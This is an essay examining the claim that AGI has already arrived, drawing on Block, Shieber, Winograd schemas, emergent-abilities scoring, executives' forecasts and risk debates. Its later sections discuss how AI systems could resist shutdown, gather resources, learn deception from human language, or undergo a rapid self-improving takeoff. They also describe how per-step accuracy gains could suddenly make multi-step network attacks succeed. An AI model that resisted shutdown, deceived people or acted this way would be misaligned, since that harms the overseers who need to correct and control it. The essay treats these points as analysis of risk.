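Block had described an imaginary machine that challenges the rule. There is an enormous but finite number of conversations that two people could type in an hour, taking turns of one sentence each. Programmers find and store all those in which one party always replies sensibly. When the examiner types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and prints its second sentence. After the examiner's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine can reply sensibly to anything,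 but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since any wit in its replies comes from the programmers.

Improving the test doesn't help against this machine. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig recommend novel questions that a system cannot answer from memory, but this machine has already stored answers to every question that could be asked in the hour. For a longer test, the programmers could in principle store longer conversations.

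In practice nobody could build it. Block supposed, arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words. There would then be 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 such sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated the physical limit on how long a machine could converse using memorized replies. Speech carries about 16.7 bits of information per second (200 words a minute at 5 bits a word), so there are about 2^(16.7t) possible conversations lasting t seconds. A machine that can store S bits can therefore converse for at most log₂(S)/16.7 seconds. A machine as large as the universe, storing one bit in every Planck volume, which is vastly smaller than an atom, would run out of replies in under 37 seconds, or about 27 if signals must have time to travel across it. A machine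 one mile in radius, with a more reasonable trillion bits per cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds.

Block's answer to objections of this kind was that he was refuting a definition of intelligence, which requires only that the machine be logically possible. Both men can be right, because any machine that people could actually build would need more than stored conversations to pass a long conversation test, so passing is strong evidence of intelligence. But this reasoning treats the test as evidence about what happens inside the machine, and so accepts Block's view that the inner process matters. Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects that view in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

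Block's example does not support those who insist that intelligence requires symbols. He thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that Martians were intelligent because their minds worked differently from ours. His argument rules out only certain processes, such as looking up stored replies, and does not require any particular one.

A language model is not a lookup table of this kind. But Block also imagined a hybrid that combines a smaller store of conversations with tricks like those in Weizenbaum's program. Critics who suspect that developers have trained models on the test questions have a similar worry, and the longer, less predictable tests that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig want are the right way to address it.

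### Human exceptionalism and consciousness

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suggested that some people will accept no evidence of AGI because they want to keep something special for humanity, as earlier generations wanted the Earth to be the centre of the universe. They agreed that people have something special but did not think it was general intelligence.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig then considered the view that an AGI must have agency. A screwdriver has a purpose, but the agency belongs to whoever made it or uses it, and the same is true of a program that only reads printed text. They thought a general system was harder to dismiss as a tool, because its skills go beyond what its makers imagined and it can write prompts for itself. As an example, they used a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, of whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million online. The AI might study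 what sells, design a product, negotiate with a manufacturer by email and revise the design after customers complain.

Such a system chooses many of its own steps, but a person has chosen the goal. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who are willing to call AI intelligent, also say that its makers impose its goals. Whether this matters depends on what "intelligence" means. Many AI researchers mean the ability to achieve whatever goals a system has. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the definition could also include the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing. On that view, a system that never questions its instructions lacks part of intelligence.

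Agüera y Arcas and Norvig have a simpler case for leaving consciousness out of the definition. Nobody knows how to measure consciousness in a machine. A model's own answer is unreliable evidence because it depends on training and prompting, and the makers of ChatGPT and Bard had trained them to say that they were not conscious. Above all, no theory of consciousness "would alter measured competence at any task". Even Hanna gave them some credit for separating consciousness from intelligence, though she disliked that they described the opposing view as resting on "untestable spiritual beliefs".

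That description is unfair to some opponents. The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet, and asked why a simulation of mental processes should have mental processes. His argument does not depend on thinking highly of humanity. Agüera y Arcas's answer starts from Turing's universal machine, which imitates other machines exactly. If intelligence consists in what a system does, then a perfect imitation of intelligence is intelligence, just as a simulated sum is a real sum. Searle and Agüera y Arcas disagree about whether thinking is more like a sum or a storm in this respect.

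Agüera y Arcas has moved away from the essay's neutrality about consciousness. In 2023 he and Norvig wrote that the debate "isn't currently resolvable". By 2025 he had defined consciousness as the ability to model other minds, including how those minds model one's own, and concluded that today's AI models have it. He argued they could not work as helpful assistants without this ability. If so, consciousness affects competence, and the main reason for keeping it out of the definition of AGI no longer holds. The 2023 position is easier to defend because it does not depend on any theory of consciousness.

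### Economic worry and the choice of a definition

The essay's economic explanation contrasts 1956 with 2023. When researchers met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to plan thinking machines, most Americans were optimistic about technology and shared widely, if unequally, in the wealth it produced. By 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote, the poor were getting poorer and the rich richer, so they found it hard not to hear economic insecurity in a critic's description of AI as "neither artificial nor intelligent". Hanna objected that the 1950s were also the years of Jim Crow segregation, and that today's inequality continues that period instead of reversing it. Bender took the remark about insecurity as an attempt to discredit the critics.

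Agüera y Arcas and Norvig cited David Hume's complaint that writers slip from statements about what is to conclusions about what ought to be. They worried mainly about the opposite slip, in which people who dislike what AGI might do to society deny that it exists. They wanted a direct discussion of who benefits from AGI and who is harmed. Bender replied that they were confusing that discussion themselves by announcing an AGI that did not exist.

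Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, one of whom worked at Google Research, call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. Someone who calls behaviour intelligent is partly saying that it is good or desirable, so anyone who defines AGI has to decide which abilities are worth having. They give the essay as an example. When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that models already had the "most important parts" of AGI, they implied, without saying why, that translation and writing code, which the models did well, were more important than arithmetic and sticking to facts, which the models did badly.

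This is a strong objection to the phrase "most important parts", and it limits the appeal to Hume but does not refute it. People make value judgements when they choose a definition, but whether a given model meets that definition is a question of fact, and disliking the answer is no reason to deny it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not consider value judgements a flaw in a definition either, but they want people to make them openly.

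### Explaining a view and refuting it

The essay's remarks about exceptionalism and economic insecurity don't show that the sceptics were wrong. Even if every sceptic in 2023 had feared for their job, the models might still have fallen short of AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also presented no survey or other evidence that these motives were common. Both have links to Google, so they may have motives of their own.

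The essay's discussion of metrics and rival theories is better because it mostly answers arguments. Explaining people's motives can also be useful. An outsider might reasonably take widespread doubt among experts as evidence that AGI has not arrived, and would give that doubt less weight on learning that the experts had a stake in the answer. But the experts' motives affect only how far to trust their opinions, so their arguments still need answers.

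Several critics, including Melanie Mitchell, took offence. Chen and colleagues drew a similar complaint in 2026 for writing that the case for AGI was straightforward after clearing away "certain confusions" and avoiding "anthropocentric biases". A commenter on Daily Nous replied that a compelling argument would not need to imply such things about those who disagree.

Agüera y Arcas was still offering this kind of explanation in 2026. He told the Poggio Lab that year that he found it "extremely confusing" that people still denied that models had general intelligence, when the models, though uneven, were better than he was at many things. In his experience, ordinary people are comfortable calling AI intelligent, but specialists have qualms. He suggested that specialists have more at stake in their theories of intelligence and, "a little cynically", that clever researchers may be more attached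 to being exceptional.

He offered this as an anecdote, and the pattern may have other explanations. Specialists may hesitate because they know more about how models fail. The Chauncey Gardiner effect would also produce the pattern if people who know less about the technology are more easily impressed by fluent speech.

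## What the claim changes in forecasts and in arguments about risk

If AGI means breadth, as it does for Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, then it has already arrived, and forecasters have to ask about something more specific, such as when a model will be able to keep a company's accounts unsupervised. The claim also matters for arguments about danger, because many warnings about AI are warnings about AGI.

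### Dating something that has already happened

Norvig told Info-Tech Research Group that the change came "in, say, 2022 or so", the year of ChatGPT. Agüera y Arcas gives two earlier dates in *What is Intelligence?* (2025). He writes that "real AI" seemingly arrived in 2021 with LaMDA, the Google chatbot that changed his mind about next-word prediction. In another passage, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Google's Blaise Aguera y Arcas*, he says AGI arrived at roughly the time language models beat the Winograd schema challenge, around 2019.

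Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed that challenge in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. It consists of paired sentences in which changing a word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. A reader has to know something about containers to tell which is meant, because the grammar is the same in both sentences. Kocijan, Davis, Gary Marcus and colleagues (2023) report that several systems had passed 90% accuracy by 2019.

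Those systems are a poor choice for the first AGI because their developers had fine-tuned them on Winograd-style problems, which makes them narrow by the Noema essay's rule. The language models they were built on may have been more general, but the Winograd scores are not evidence of that.

A date from outside Google fits the rule better. The novelist Robin Sloan, in *Winter Garden*, picks 2020, when OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The paper showed that GPT-3, then the largest model of its kind, could handle a wide range of language tasks from a few examples in the prompt. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig consider this in-context learning the most important kind of generality, so the paper seems a more natural landmark than the Winograd results or ChatGPT.

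A spread of three years barely weakens the claim that AGI is here, because neither man thinks it arrived at a single moment. Norvig compares AI with the smartphone, which would have looked like a "singularity" if it had replaced the trip to the library in one day. People got used to it because it came gradually. When he shared the Noema essay on LinkedIn, Norvig wrote that AGI "is not solved, but it has arrived", like powered flight at Kitty Hawk in 1903. The spread does weaken his historical comparisons like this one, because the flight has a definite date and anyone watching could see whether the aeroplane had left the ground.

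### Google colleagues a decade apart

Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, told Axios in May 2026 that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030, though 2029 was possible. He holds AGI to a much stricter standard. Digifella's *Demis Hassabis on AGI’s Imminent Arrival and AI’s Scientific Transformation* (2026) describes his "Einstein Test", which an AI would pass if, knowing only what people knew in 1901, it could come up with something like special relativity by 1905. He told Big Technology that AGI might need one or two more big breakthroughs, such as better memory or continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from experience after its training ends.

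Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's work on its Gemini models, takes a position between the two. According to Z Finance's *对话Gemini负责人* (2026), he thinks many people would have said AGI had arrived if they had seen today's models seven years earlier, but that the models still lack the most important piece, continual learning from real experience.

Agüera y Arcas agrees that this piece is missing. He told the Poggio Lab that a leading model can now hold roughly the whole of *The Lord of the Rings* in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. But a context window isn't long-term memory. Models get worse as it fills up, because they don't forget anything and lose track of which instructions have replaced earlier ones. So three senior people at Google largely agree about what the models lack, but they would date AGI anywhere from about 2019 to about 2030, almost entirely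 because they define it differently.

Norvig and Agüera y Arcas both defend the early dates with a thought experiment like Vinyals's. Norvig imagines showing a current chatbot to people in 1990, Agüera y Arcas to people in 2000, and both are sure that those people would call it AGI. They are probably right about the first reaction. But people would be judging after a short conversation, when fluent speech is most misleading, and might change their minds after relying on the chatbot at work for a month. The thought experiment is better evidence that people have raised the standard than that they were wrong to raise it. Some of the old standards were guesses about which tests only a generally intelligent machine could pass, and it is reasonable to drop a guess that turns out to be wrong.

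### Forecasts without definitions

Hindustan Times lists forecasts that technology executives had made by about 2025. Elon Musk expected AGI the next year, Sam Altman of OpenAI in 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia by 2029, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft in around ten years. They may each have meant something different by AGI, and nobody can score the forecasts properly afterwards. When Huang announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, he gave no definition, so it is impossible to tell whether progress had beaten his forecast by about three years or he had started to use the word differently.

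Agüera y Arcas has made a more useful kind of forecast. He told Crockett (2025), in *Is There Anything "Artificial" About Artificial Intelligence?*, that a "golden" mathematics test would consist entirely of unsolved conjectures, whose answers cannot be in the training data. Any score above zero would show that a model had done something correct and creative, and he thought models were close to doing this. Within months, Marcus and his opponents were arguing about how much credit models deserved for the open problems they had solved, so the forecast came true under any definition of AGI. Agüera y Arcas does not use the test as his threshold for intelligence, since most people would score zero.

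People can still disagree about a named outcome, however. Norvig recalls a meeting at which economists and AI researchers predicted economic growth about twenty years ahead. The median was about 10%, but the answers ranged from 1,000% to the complete destruction of civilisation. They disagreed about the future itself, so no definition of AGI would have made them agree.

Money has also depended on what counts as AGI. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft originally excluded AGI from the technology Microsoft could use, and let OpenAI's board decide when AGI had arrived. If the board had adopted the essay's definition, Microsoft could have lost the right to use the models behind ChatGPT. In October 2025 the two companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so.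 The choice of definition could therefore determine when the payments stopped.

### Smooth progress and sudden success

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made one direct argument about risk in 2023. Researchers had noticed that some skills, including five-digit arithmetic, seemed to be absent from small models and then to appear abruptly in larger ones, and called these skills "emergent abilities". Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo found that the abruptness can come from the scoring. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, earlier improvement doesn't show up in the scores.

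Suppose an answer has five digits, a model gets each digit right with probability p, and its errors are independent. The chance of a perfect answer is then p⁵. For a task with fifty steps that must all go right, it is p⁵⁰.

| Accuracy per digit or step | All 5 right | All 50 right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 3% | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 61% |
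| 0.999 | 99.5% | 95% |

When only perfect five-digit answers count, the score stays near zero while accuracy per digit rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and later jumps to 59% and then 95% as accuracy improves further. Giving partial credit for each correct digit shows steady improvement throughout. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concluded that general intelligence is continuous: "More is more" and not "more is different". They thought this cast doubt on the fear that superintelligent abilities, or even consciousness, could suddenly and mysteriously emerge.

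This is a good answer to the idea that new abilities come from nowhere. It is much less reassuring about danger, because real tasks, like the original arithmetic test, often give no credit for partial success. If an attack on a computer network has fifty steps that all have to work, a model that gets 90% of steps right will succeed about once in two hundred attempts, and one that gets 99% right will succeed three times in five. Steady improvement on each step can therefore produce a sudden rise in successful attacks, which is what matters to the victim.

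Real tasks are more forgiving than the table in some ways. An agent that notices its mistakes can try a step again, and an attacker who loses little by failing may be content with one success in two hundred. In such cases harm would begin earlier and grow more gradually. The finding can also help forecasters estimate when a whole task will become feasible, but only if they know which steps matter and measure accuracy on each of them in advance. Hassabis told Axios that Anthropic's Mythos model had caught businesses and governments unawares, and called it "a good warning shot across the bow". The people training the model may have seen its progress differently.

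Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, argue that economic transformation depends on coordination thresholds as well as AI skills, so tests of a single AI working alone miss much of what matters. If they are right, the skills of individual agents could improve smoothly while their combined effect on markets and wages came suddenly.

Smooth curves don't guarantee a gradual future, for two further reasons. First, the curves that Schaeffer and his colleagues studied show performance against model size, not time, so performance can still rise quickly if developers enlarge their models quickly. Second, the best-known argument for a sudden superintelligence relies on feedback, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, rather than on emergent abilities. Hassabis said in May 2026 that all the leading laboratories were focused on this, but that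 so far he saw only "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers more productive but the systems don't improve on their own.

### What Norvig and Agüera y Arcas worry about

Norvig addresses the feedback argument. He describes a "hard takeoff" in which one team's model doubles in ability in a week, then in a day, then in an hour, and leaves the rest of the world behind. He doesn't believe this will happen, because the top groups have stayed roughly level so far and he expects that to continue. That is a fair reason to doubt that one company will get far ahead of the others, but a weaker reason to doubt a rapid takeoff, since several companies could accelerate together and remain level.

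His own worries are about what people will do with AI. Technology has made it cheaper to impose one's will on others, so that a set of drones can now do what once took an aircraft carrier group, and he thinks AI will give small groups still more power. He can imagine a future model that lacks a method for making a deadly pathogen but suggests some ideas based on general biochemistry. He would have liked a record of dangerous requests, but that is impossible with freely downloadable models, and he now thinks it is too late to stop them. Misinformation worries him somewhat less, because cheap labour already produces plenty of junk and the hard part is building the networks that spread it. He also fears that wealth will become more concentrated, because digital products cost almost nothing to copy.

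Norvig expects AI's benefits to outweigh its harms. He thinks existing law covers most misuse, but worries that governments move too slowly to keep up. He is more hopeful about independent certification, and has joined an AI safety board at Underwriters Laboratories, whose stickers once persuaded Americans that their toasters were safe. Certification works for a toaster because its maker knows how people will use it. A general model would be harder to certify because people can use it for tasks its maker didn't anticipate, which is also why Norvig calls it general.

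Agüera y Arcas is more dismissive of the idea that AI might turn on people. He told Crockett that anxiety about "runaway malign AI" reveals more about human psychology than about real dangers, such as nuclear weapons and climate change. He thinks Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), imagined an alien intelligence superb at adversarial games, like "a kind of superintelligent spider". In his view, developers instead got general AI by training models on human language, and the results are "very human, for good and for ill".

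This counts against one picture of dangerous AI but not against Bostrom's main argument, which is that a capable system with almost any goal has reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Such a system needn't think like a spider, since plenty of humans have pursued power by deceiving others, and a model could learn that from human language too. Agüera y Arcas also argues that no single "correct" alignment with human values exists, because people disagree. He is right that they disagree, but this affects whose wishes an AI should follow, and engineers would still have to make it follow those wishes reliably.

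He does expect upheaval. He compares the present with the century after 1870, when J. R. R. Tolkien could grow up with cavalry charges and live to see the hydrogen bomb, and he worries about whether politics, the economy and social media can cope. So his confidence that AI won't run out of control doesn't depend on progress being slow.

### An AGI that "may arrive"

In their September 2026 essay, Agüera y Arcas, Benjamin Bratton and James Manyika write that AGI "may arrive" through societies of agents, which at first seems hard to reconcile with "already here". Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes the essay's description of an agent as something that "appears singular, but is a multitude", a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools. Bratton and colleagues argue that a well-organised group of models can often outperform a single, nominally smarter model.

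Some of the essay's wording may reflect where it was published and who co-wrote it. It belongs to a DeepMind Institute series that Manyika, Hassabis and Shane Legg introduced with the words "As we near AGI", and Agüera y Arcas's two co-authors may not share his view that AGI came years ago.

Both claims can be true if one is about single models, which became general some time between 2019 and 2022, and the other is about networks of models, tools and people, which may become capable of far more. This fits his book, which describes the brain as a society of smaller intelligences. But it requires two meanings of "AGI", and the newer one is hard to apply. Universities and companies have long been able to do things that no single member could, and nobody calls them artificial general intelligence. If people are part of the network, anyone using the newer meaning has to say how much of the work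 the machines must do before the whole counts as artificial.

The change matters for safety whatever we call the result. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, points out that asking whether a given model is safe becomes less useful when the behaviour depends on how someone has connected many models, tools and permissions. He wants regulators to ask who designed the connections, what they permit, and who is responsible for the outcome.

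### Whether the early label helps

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig ended their essay with questions they wanted people to ask in 2023, including who benefits from AGI and who is harmed. Saying that AGI is already here might make those questions more urgent, since people who expect it in 2030 may feel they can wait. But people can ask who a technology harms without calling it AGI. Norvig regrets that the technology industry failed to foresee how social media would spread addiction and misinformation, and people recognized those harms without the label. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna discuss the present harms of AI at length while denying that AGI exists.

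Saying that AGI has already arrived could also make it sound harmless. Hassabis said in May 2026 that society had only a few years to prepare for AGI. He had just told Google's developer conference that "We're at the foothills of the singularity", and he admitted to Axios that he chose such provocative words partly to make governments and economists pay attention. Someone who has been told that AGI arrived in 2022, and that it made up court cases and made arithmetic mistakes, could easily dismiss his warning. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves wrote that AGI "poses significant risks" and treated superintelligence as a separate project, but a reader who remembers only the title would miss both points.

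No survey has measured how often people reason this way, so the size of the problem is a guess. It still seems the more serious of the two effects, because the early label adds little to the discussion of present harms and can confuse the discussion of future ones. Writers can avoid this confusion by naming the specific capability that concerns them. Norvig and Hassabis mean different things by "AGI", but both would understand the same thing by "a system that can break into computer networks without human help could be dangerous".
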